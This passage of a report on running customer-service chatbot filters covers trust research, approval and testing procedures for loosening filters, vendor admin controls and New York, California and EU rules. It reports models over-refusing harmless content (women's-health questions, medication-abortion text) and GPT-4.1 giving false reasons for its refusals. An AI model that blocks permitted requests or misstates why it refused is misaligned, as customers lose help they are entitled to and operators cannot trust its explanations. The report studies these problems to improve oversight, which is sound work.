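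In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about general-purpose chatbots, 49% of participants said their trust had not changed after experiences with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model invents. Another 20% reported a slight loss of trust, and 31% a large one. These figures are less reliable than trust ratings taken before and after an error, because people can misjudge how their own attitudes have changed.

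Some people in the last group seem to have lost trust when they saw an example of a hallucination in the survey. One wrote, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." This suggests that a single public incident could reduce trust among customers who have never received a false answer themselves, although the survey did not test that.

About 11% of participants also said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation, for example at work or when making an important decision. One participant relied heavily on chatbots for everyday questions and purchasing decisions. A shop's customers may therefore check its chatbot's answers less carefully than medical advice, and so be more likely to miss a wrong price or refund rule.

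The kind of error matters as well. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise, sorted people's comments on three kinds of error. The table shows the share of comments that expressed some of the main reactions:

| Reaction | Factual error | Biased answer | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of trust | 9% | – | 18% |
| Trust depends on how the AI performs in future | 12% | 2% | 20% |
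| The error is serious | 9% | 19% | 8% |
| The error is minor | 18% | 40% | – |
| The person will change how they use AI | 9% | – | 15% |

A dash means the study lists no figure for that reaction. Hallucinations led to about twice as many comments about lost trust as factual errors did. People may forgive a chatbot more readily for outdated knowledge than for making something up. About 11% of the comments on factual errors blamed missing or old information. The biased answer divided people most, drawing both the largest share of comments that called the error serious and the largest share that called it minor.

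These figures come from comments, so a person who did not mention trust may still have lost some. The biased answer is also the closest thing to an offensive answer in these studies. None of them had a company's assistant insult a customer, so how much an insult damages the brand is still largely guesswork.

### From the chatbot to the company

Two sets of experiments are closer to customer service. In *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, participants imagined asking an online shop's chatbot about products and special offers. In both experiments, those who received more false information rated its service quality significantly lower. The study compared more false information with less, so it does not show how one false answer affects ratings compared with none.

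The researchers link the lower ratings to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. They also mention earlier research in which many consumers chose AI-written travel plans despite the errors in them, because the plans seemed impartial and personal. A convenient chatbot may therefore keep its users even when they know it makes mistakes.

Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, measured brand avoidance, the deliberate decision not to use a brand that is available and affordable. They ran three experiments with 641 participants in total, the first two about a failed restaurant booking and the third about a failed doctor's appointment booking. People avoided the brand more when a chatbot was responsible for the failure than when an employee was. The difference was larger for critical services, and avoidance was also higher when the chatbot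 had fewer human features.

Kuanr and colleagues attribute this to stress. Customers dealing with a person may feel they can still sort the problem out, while those dealing with a chatbot may see no way to change the result and so avoid the brand. If that is right, a quick hand-over to staff should reduce the damage. Kuanr and colleagues also cite research in which customers blamed the company more than the chatbot because they thought the chatbot had less control.

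Other research they cite found that people were less willing to complain to others about a failed recommendation from an AI than about one from a human. Some customers may therefore leave without telling anyone, and a company that watches only for complaints would miss them.

Kuanr and colleagues recommend human-like chatbots with a friendly style, but the chatbot Olive shows the limits of this advice. Customers may welcome a kind apology when a booking fails, but a chatbot can give one without pretending to have a mother, as Olive did. RNZ quotes a user who wrote that Olive's banter wasted time and made them hate it.

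*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* distinguishes failures of competence (inability to do the job), integrity (dishonesty) and benevolence (harm through neglect), each of which damages the corresponding kind of trust. One kind of failure can also damage another kind of trust. Air Canada's wrong answer was a failure of competence, but when the airline refused to honour it, a customer could easily have concluded that the company was dishonest too. Paying the refund at once would have cost the airline less than the tribunal's order and might have kept customers from doubting its honesty.

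### No direct comparison with refusals

No published study appears to compare how much trust a company loses when its chatbot refuses a request with how much it loses when the chatbot gives a false, harmful or offensive reply. The experiments with failed bookings come closest to customer service, but a failed booking resembles a refusal as much as it does a harmful answer, since the customer does not get what they came for.

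Nahar and colleagues found that participants preferred false answers to refusals, but they could not make this comparison either, because every group in their experiment saw false answers. They suggest that users' impressions of a system change over time. An occasional refusal may seem cautious, but repeated refusals may make the system seem incompetent, and a history of good answers may make people more tolerant of a later mistake. A fair comparison would therefore have to show participants a series of answers.

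In such an experiment, the chatbot could first give every participant several correct answers. Each participant would then get one randomly chosen reply, which could be another correct answer, a refusal, a false answer or a rude one. Participants would rate their trust in the chatbot and the company before this last reply, after it, and after learning whether it was true. The experiment should use volunteers in a simulation, because a company should not give real customers false or abusive replies.

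The results would help with a question that satisfaction scores cannot settle, namely when it is better to refuse than to risk a false answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is false, q the probability that the customer finds out, L the trust lost when they do, and R the trust lost through a refusal. If a correct answer leaves trust unchanged, refusing protects trust when

p × q × L > R

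Suppose a discovered false answer lowers trust by 1 point on a five-point scale and a refusal lowers it by 0.2. If customers discover every false answer, the company should refuse whenever the answer has more than a 20% chance of being false. If they discover only a quarter of them, the threshold rises to 80%. These figures are illustrative and leave out people who might read about the mistake in the news.

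The formula also shows why a company should not base its decision on trust alone. Under the formula, the company has less reason to prevent mistakes when customers discover fewer of them. But a pharmacy customer who takes too many tablets on a chatbot's advice can be harmed without ever learning that the advice was wrong.

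## Who may change the settings, and how changes are checked

Anyone with access to the right administration page can usually change a content filter in seconds, but it can take weeks to find out how the change affected customers. A company therefore needs to decide in advance who may request a change, who may approve it, and how staff will test it and undo it.

### One request, from complaint to approval

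Suppose eleven customers complain in one month that the online pharmacy's assistant will not discuss thrush cream, and the customer service manager asks for a looser filter. Most blocked customers never complain, so eleven complaints are a poor measure of the size of the problem. The manager asks the technical team to search the logs, and they find that the sexual-content filter blocked 500 of 20,000 conversations about women's health over three months.

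The request should name the exact change, in this case a higher threshold for sexual content only in conversations about women's health. It should also explain why a smaller change would not be enough. The pharmacy could leave the filter alone and add a pharmacist link to the fallback message, but staff would then have to answer hundreds of simple questions by hand.

Someone has to decide whether the risk is acceptable and answer for the result. Here that is the chief pharmacist. The customer service manager is a poor choice, because the manager's figures improve whenever the assistant handles more conversations. The engineer who makes the change can judge whether it works, but not whether a risk to patients is worth taking. If one person does all these jobs, as may happen in a small firm, a colleague should at least read the evidence before the change goes live.

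The chief pharmacist needs to see real examples of what the new setting would let through, along with the assistant's replies. If the chief pharmacist approves the change, the team records the old and new levels, the reason, the evidence, and the names of those who requested and approved it. The record should also include the date the exception ends unless somebody renews it. Otherwise the exception may be forgotten, like the topic settings described earlier.

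### Testing on saved conversations

A filter normally gives the same text the same score, so the team can replay old messages to see which ones a new threshold would have blocked. The team copies the 20,000 conversations, removes names and addresses, and runs each customer's messages through the filter at the old and new settings. If only the threshold has changed, the looser setting cannot block a message that the stricter one passed, so staff need to read only the conversations in which a blocked message now passes.

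Suppose there are 220 of these, and staff judge 212 harmless and 8 in need of a block, such as crude remarks about the pharmacist. With F as the cost of a false block and M as the cost of a miss, as before, the change is worthwhile if

212 × F > 8 × M

or in other words if a miss is less than 26.5 times as bad as a false block. For crude remarks that is an easy decision. An average can hide a serious case, though. If one of the eight customers was describing an assault, that customer needed a person to take over, whichever threshold the pharmacy chooses.

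If staff find no harmful messages in a random sample of n messages, the true share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 220 messages, that is 1.4%. Past customers may also not have sent the worst messages the assistant will receive, so the team should add some of its own, including deliberate attempts to get round the filter.

Answers are harder to replay. A blocked message has no saved answer, so a trial copy of the assistant has to write one, preferably several times because the wording varies each time. The replay also becomes unreliable after the first reply that differs from the original. For example, a customer who wrote "no help at all, bye" after a fallback message would have written something else after a proper answer.

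### Labelling without blocking

Saved conversations are always somewhat out of date, so companies can also check changes on live messages. In label-only mode, a filter scores these messages and records what it would have done, without interfering. Amazon's NONE action, mentioned earlier, works this way.

To test the looser threshold, the pharmacy keeps using the existing filter to decide what to block, while a second copy labels the same messages at the new threshold. Staff read the messages on which the two disagree. They still can't see how customers would react, because customers' messages are still blocked or allowed under the old threshold. The assistant can write answers to the blocked messages in the background for staff to check, without sending them to customers. This requires an extra run of the model for each blocked message.

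The same arrangement also works for a new or stricter filter. A company that has never used a harassment filter can learn in two weeks how many ordinary complaints the filter would have stopped. But because the filter only labels messages during the trial, the trial needs an end date, and something else has to do the blocking until then.

The company also has to decide who reads the labels, and when. If the filter labels a message as suicidal on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the company has a record of a warning it did not act on. The most serious labels should alert a member of staff immediately, even during a trial.

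### Release, reversal and what to count

The pharmacy might apply the new setting to 5% of customers for a month, then to 25%, then to everyone. Each conversation should keep the setting it started with, so that no customer has one question answered and the next blocked for no visible reason.

A small release shows whether the software works and whether false blocks have fallen, but it provides almost no evidence about missed violations. If the assistant has 100,000 conversations a month and 0.5% of them break the rules, a 5% release contains about 25 violations. If the share the filter catches fell from 98% to 90%, the expected number of misses would rise from 0.5 to 2.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Evidence about misses has to come from the replay and the team's own test messages.

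The team should save the old configuration, practise restoring it, and write down what would trigger a reversal, such as one confirmed answer that gives a dangerous dose. Anyone on duty should be able to restore the stricter setting without asking, but loosening it again should need approval. Because hasty tightening can also harm people, the chief pharmacist should review the change on the next working day.

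After the release, four counts are worth watching:

| Count | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks | Staff read a random sample of blocked conversations | The total number of blocks also rises when abuse rises |
| Misses | Staff read conversations that passed, especially those just below the threshold | A lack of complaints may mean that nobody noticed |
| Appeals | The software counts customers who contest a block, and how often staff agree with them | Few customers appeal if the button is hard to find |
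| Hand-overs | The software counts conversations that a member of staff actually joined | A fall may mean solved problems or customers who gave up |

Many companies treat a fall in hand-overs as a success. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, objects that a customer who gives up after the third irrelevant answer looks the same in these figures as one whose problem is solved. Counting how many customers come back within three days is a useful check for those who still need help, though it misses those who have gone for good.

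### Three ways to restrict the switch

The procedure works only if the platform stops people from bypassing it. Companies have published several quite different designs, and the best documented are for assistants that employees use. Customers should never be able to turn off a shop's filter, but these designs are still useful models for deciding which staff can.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, has a protection against harmful content that most employees cannot switch off. Some employees need to switch it off because they review threats, investigate harassment or work on criminal cases. According to Asböck's *Admins can configure harmful content protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the policy that allows this is off by default, and an administrator first has to assign it to selected users. Those users then get a switch in their chat window. Microsoft says that the switch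 affects only the current conversation and that protection returns in every new one. Defences against manipulation and copyright violations stay on throughout.

This design prevents the most common accident, which is loosening a filter for one task and forgetting to tighten it again. But a user cannot turn the protection back on within a conversation, so an investigator who has finished with a set of threats and asks for a polite letter in the same window is still working without it. The user also does not have to give a reason for turning it off. Microsoft describes no expiry date for the permission, so an employee who moves from investigations to marketing could keep it until an administrator notices.

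In Slack, the workplace messaging service, only owners and administrators can change the content filter for AI features, a single setting with three levels. The Default level is meant to block violent language, hate speech, sexual content, illegal activity and attempts to manipulate the assistant. The Maximum level also targets attempts to profile colleagues, for example by performance. The None level removes the content filters but leaves Slack's other safeguards in place.

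The setting names are clear and ordinary users cannot loosen the filters, but the choice is crude. Slack says a company may want to adjust the setting if the filters block legitimate searches for security information. An administrator who chooses None for that reason also removes the filters for hate speech and sexual content. Slack's guide mentions no second approval or automatic return to Default, so one person can make the change, and it lasts until somebody reverses it.

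*Control 1.27*, the guide for financial firms, ties the minimum level to the risk of the assistant. It covers the three-level setting for individual prompts in Copilot Studio:

| Type of assistant | Minimum level | Looser level for one topic | Tests before launch | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Moderate | The assistant's author decides | Recommended | Quarterly |
| Team | High | Needs documented approval | Required | Monthly |
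| Customer-facing or regulated | High | Moderate with a written justification, never Low | Required, with attempts to get round the filter | Weekly |

An assistant's author proposes a filter level and justifies it in writing, an administrator reviews requests to lower it, and a manager responsible for model risk examines the reasoning and the test results. This division of work makes it hard for one frustrated employee to loosen a customer assistant's filters unnoticed.

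The guide is a published project, not a regulator's rule, and is somewhat inconsistent, since one passage requires the High setting for every topic of a customer-facing assistant while others allow Moderate with a justification. A more serious weakness is that its six criteria for checking the control don't include how many legitimate customers the filter blocks. A pharmacy could meet all six while its assistant refused every question about contraception. The best design for a customer assistant would probably combine the guide's approvals with Copilot's automatic expiry and add a limit on false blocks.

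Even sensible permissions can conflict. AWS's *Using global controls in Amazon Q Business* describes an assistant for company data that administrators can bar from using the model's general knowledge in its answers. If they also let users send questions directly to the model, users can still get answers based on that knowledge. This direct access is on by default for installations created after 31 October 2024. Older installations kept their existing setting, so two assistants in the same company could behave differently depending on when they were created.

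### When nobody touches the setting

A provider's update can change how an assistant behaves even if its settings stay the same. New documents or new kinds of customer questions can have the same effect.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tracked changes in providers' models and filters in the summer of 2025. Dai, Lurie and colleagues collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, such as gun policy and the death penalty, and used the same version of each page throughout. About every two weeks, they used software to prompt OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each page, and counted the refusals. They added GPT-5 after its release in August. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter every week.

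The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the pages on average. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 started to refuse text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. A pharmacy that used GPT-5 might have found its assistant more likely to refuse to discuss one of its medicines.

The study is good evidence that refusals shift, but weaker evidence of the cause. The second change came around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on mailed abortion pills, but that may be a coincidence. Each of the 52 categories contains only dozens of pages, so a handful of refusals can noticeably change a category's rate, and with so many categories some rates will jump by chance. Customers also ask chatbots questions rather than asking them to repeat encyclopedia articles, so a company cannot assume that its own assistant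 changed by the same amount.

A company can adapt the method cheaply by writing a few hundred harmless questions that customers really ask and some harmful ones, sending them to the assistant every week, and comparing the results with the previous week's. Suppose the assistant now refuses ten harmless questions that it answered the week before, and answers one that it had refused. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the team should investigate. The company can make such changes less likely by choosing a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, though the provider may still update the filter separately.

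The software should also detect unfamiliar errors. GPT-5 sometimes refused with an error code missing from OpenAI's documentation. If developers had not planned for that code, their assistant might show customers a technical fault instead of the fallback message.

### Notice, a reason and a way to object

Customers cannot see these procedures, but they can reasonably expect to know that they are talking to a machine, to learn why it declined a request, to be able to object, and to reach a person.

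On commercial AI services, the last three are often missing. Researchers at the University of Chicago, led by Lan Gao, Oscar Chen and Rachel Lee, examined the public policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about their moderation. Most companies listed what they prohibited, but often scattered the details across terms of service and help pages. Few explained how to appeal. Users generally thought the filters stopped plainly malicious content, but complained about generic explanations, slow appeals and different results for identical requests. One user wrote of being afraid of "triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not using it".

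People who post about moderation on Reddit are more likely than others to have a grievance, so the study can't show how common these problems are. Many of the users were also writers and artists, whose requests test a filter more than a question about a parcel does. The complaint about generic reasons probably also applies to customer assistants, because many of them use a single fallback message for everything.

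The Chicago researchers recommend meaningful feedback, warnings instead of blocks where possible, and public lists of banned terms. The first two suit a customer assistant well. A public list would mostly help people trying to get around the filter, while an ordinary customer needs to know only which category the message fell into and what to do next. Sometimes even the category should be left out, because somebody in distress does not need to be told that their message was classified as self-harm.

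The reason should come from the company's own records, not from the model, because a model's explanation of a refusal is just more generated text and may be false. In the first round of tests for *Longitudinal Monitoring*, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 103 of its 166 refusals. Yet it repeated many longer texts, and sometimes still cited length after the researchers had shortened the page.

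A pharmacy customer whose question is blocked wants an answer, unlike a social network user who appeals to have a post restored. The appeal button should therefore send the question to a member of staff, who answers it and marks whether the block was a mistake. This gives the company a labelled example for its next replay. The company should not loosen the filter automatically when it receives many appeals, because people who want harmful answers can press the button too.

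### What the law requires

New York City has proposed the most detailed rules on automated customer service. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the city's consumer protection department published them on 20 October 2026. They would apply to any company doing business in the city that automates all or substantially all of a customer service conversation, including with old telephone menus. The company would have to disclose the automation at the start and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner".

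Under the draft rule, a business that offered no way to reach a person would be presumed to be in violation, though it could try to prove otherwise. Brinsa describes the expected route to a person as a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is free, the company could instead offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address or a call back within a stated time.

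It would also become a deceptive practice to promise service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give customers irrelevant or wrong answers. A customer whose harmless question keeps triggering a strict filter's fallback message is in much the same situation the city wants to end, so the company would have a legal as well as a commercial reason to include another way to get help in that message.

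The rules were still a proposal on 17 November, two days before the scheduled public hearing, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Once a year, companies would have to count the conversations that their systems resolved without a transfer, and the conversations with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The fines are small, at $525 for a first violation and up to $3,500 for later ones, but companies would also have to compensate customers. Under the draft, reliance on technology is no defence, much as the tribunal held in Air Canada's case.

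California already has a narrower law, AB 1609, which covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026). They must let customers ask for a human on their website during business hours, and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day. They must also disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A small online pharmacy would be exempt from this law but not from New York's proposal.

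The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing them that day, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Penalties for high-risk systems are on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*), but that delay does not cover chatbot disclosure. Fines for breaching the transparency duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (John, 2026, *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August*).

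The Act's main duty for a customer assistant is to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty falls on the system's "provider", a word with a different meaning in the Act. A pharmacy that has an assistant built and runs it under its own name may itself be the provider, even though it rents the model. Article 50 does not cover reasons for a block, appeals or access to a person, so a chatbot that disclosed it was an AI would comply however many questions it refused.

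### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

Companies that want a fuller procedure often turn to two general documents from NIST, the American standards institute: its framework for managing AI risks and the *Generative AI Profile*, a supplement published in 2024. Both are voluntary. The profile covers hateful and violent content and false answers, and suggests actions for reducing each risk. The framework recommends that organisations document who is responsible for what, let users report problems and appeal outcomes, and plan for monitoring, overrides and changes after release. *Control 1.27* cites both documents as a basis for its own requirements.

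ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, plan changes, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements.

The pharmacy has to decide for itself whether its sexual-content filter belongs at Medium or Low, how many false blocks are too many, and how quickly staff must answer an appeal, because neither document covers these points. An auditor can confirm that the chief pharmacist approved the change and that the team kept the test results, but the certificate does not show that the threshold was right. For the thrush cream request, the pharmacy might allow at most 1% of harmless conversations to end in a block, promise a reply to every appeal within one working day, and name the person who can restore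 the old setting at night.
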